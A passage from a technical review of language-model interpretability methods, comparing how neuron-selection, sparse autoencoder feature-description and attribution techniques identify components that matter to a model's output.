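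In Chinese, by contrast, removing random neurons hurt performance more than removing the neurons CRANE selected for Chinese. Removing CRANE's selection also hurt performance in English and Vietnamese more than in Chinese. Le and Li's claim that CRANE beats both alternatives in every setting is therefore wrong, even by their own combined measure of damage and selectivity (for Chinese, 0.078 for CRANE and 0.153 for random neurons).

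The two methods also differ in both the quantity they measure and the statistic they use, since LAPE uses how often a neuron is active and CRANE uses the kurtosis of its relevance. To find out how much of the improvement comes from relevance, one would have to calculate the kurtosis of the activations too. Neither method selects the neurons with the highest values, so the test is weak evidence about strongly active neurons in particular. Disabling LAPE's neurons did less damage than disabling random ones in all three languages, perhaps because neurons that respond mainly to one language are inactive most of the time.

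Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that scores based on the output find neurons the model needs. To find neurons that help language models answer questions about everyday life in different countries, they scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the probability of the correct answer. They then subtracted its score on a version of the task without the question, and excluded neurons that only react to the names of countries.

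In gemma-3-12b-it, this picked out 8,087 neurons, fewer than 1% of the total. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on cultural questions from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%, but hardly changed accuracy on two general language tests. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy on the cultural questions at 63.6%. These questions came from different topics than those used to find the neurons. The five other models lost between 21 and 30 points on the cultural questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy on common-sense questions also fell, from 76.7% to 52.0%.

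Yamamoto and colleagues report that neurons selected by two activation-based methods, LAPE and a version of LAPE for cultures, had a negligible effect on the scores. But they couldn't reproduce the original results for the second method, so its failure may be due to their implementation. They suggest that the neurons the second method selects, which are mostly in the first and last layers, respond to words typical of a culture without storing knowledge about it.

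Activation times gradient works here even though it did so badly for input tokens. One likely reason is that each neuron is a small part of the stream, so the problem with normalization hardly affects it. Yamamoto and colleagues also combined the scores from more than 12,000 questions, which averages out much of the noise. They scored only the gate of each feed-forward neuron, which avoids counting a product twice.

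### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to study features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction is a feature. It has an activation, which is zero on most texts, and an output vector, so we can ask the same questions about it as about a neuron.

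Researchers usually describe a feature by activation maximization, using a language model to summarise what the texts that activate it most have in common. This can miss how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature stands for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war".

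They compared the usual method with two based on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's output vector by the weights that turn the residual stream into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. These results are essentially the feature's multipliers for every possible output, excluding any effect through later layers. The second fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model then turns the list into a description.

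They used two tests to judge the descriptions:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
- **Output test.** The model continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers hold the feature at a high value. They do the same with two other features. Another language model then has to pick the texts that match the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

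Across about 12,000 features and neurons in four language models, descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by a wide margin (up to 15–30%). Combining all three kinds of information generally did best on both tests, and for Gemma-2 it was 6–10% better than the best single method.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions of 100 features by hand. The activation-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "trade war". For another 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the activation-based one, and for 13 the two had no clear connection. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two kinds probably differ more often across all features.

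The output test inherently favors the second method, since both force the feature to a high value and observe the effect. More importantly, forcing a feature shows what it can do rather than how much it contributes to the output on a particular text. For example, the war feature might be strongly active in a sentence about a takeover and still have little relevance to the next word if that word is "the".

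Output-based descriptions can also cover features that both activation and relevance miss. Some features, called dead features, are never active on any text in the dataset, so their relevance is also zero. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions and token lists to write new prompts for 1,850 dead features in Gemma-2. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward blocks.

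### Tracing active features to the output

We can use Knittel and Pfister's formula again, with features in place of neurons, to find out what a feature does on a particular text. If we hold the attention weights and the divisor *Z* constant, a feature's contribution to a later feature's input is its activation times a fixed number. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features and to the output. A feature matters in the graph only if its arrows lead to something that matters, as in the earlier recursive definition of relevance.

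Relevance patching compares a component's activations on two prompts, such as sentences that differ in one name. It multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules to estimate how much swapping the activation would change the output. A component whose activation is strong but nearly the same on both prompts gets a score near zero, because the score depends on the change in activation.

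Holding the attention weights constant simplifies the calculation but has the same drawback as in CP-LRP. An active feature's role may be to determine which earlier word the model attends to. A graph with fixed attention weights leaves this effect out of the feature's score, so a low score doesn't show that the feature was unimportant to the output.
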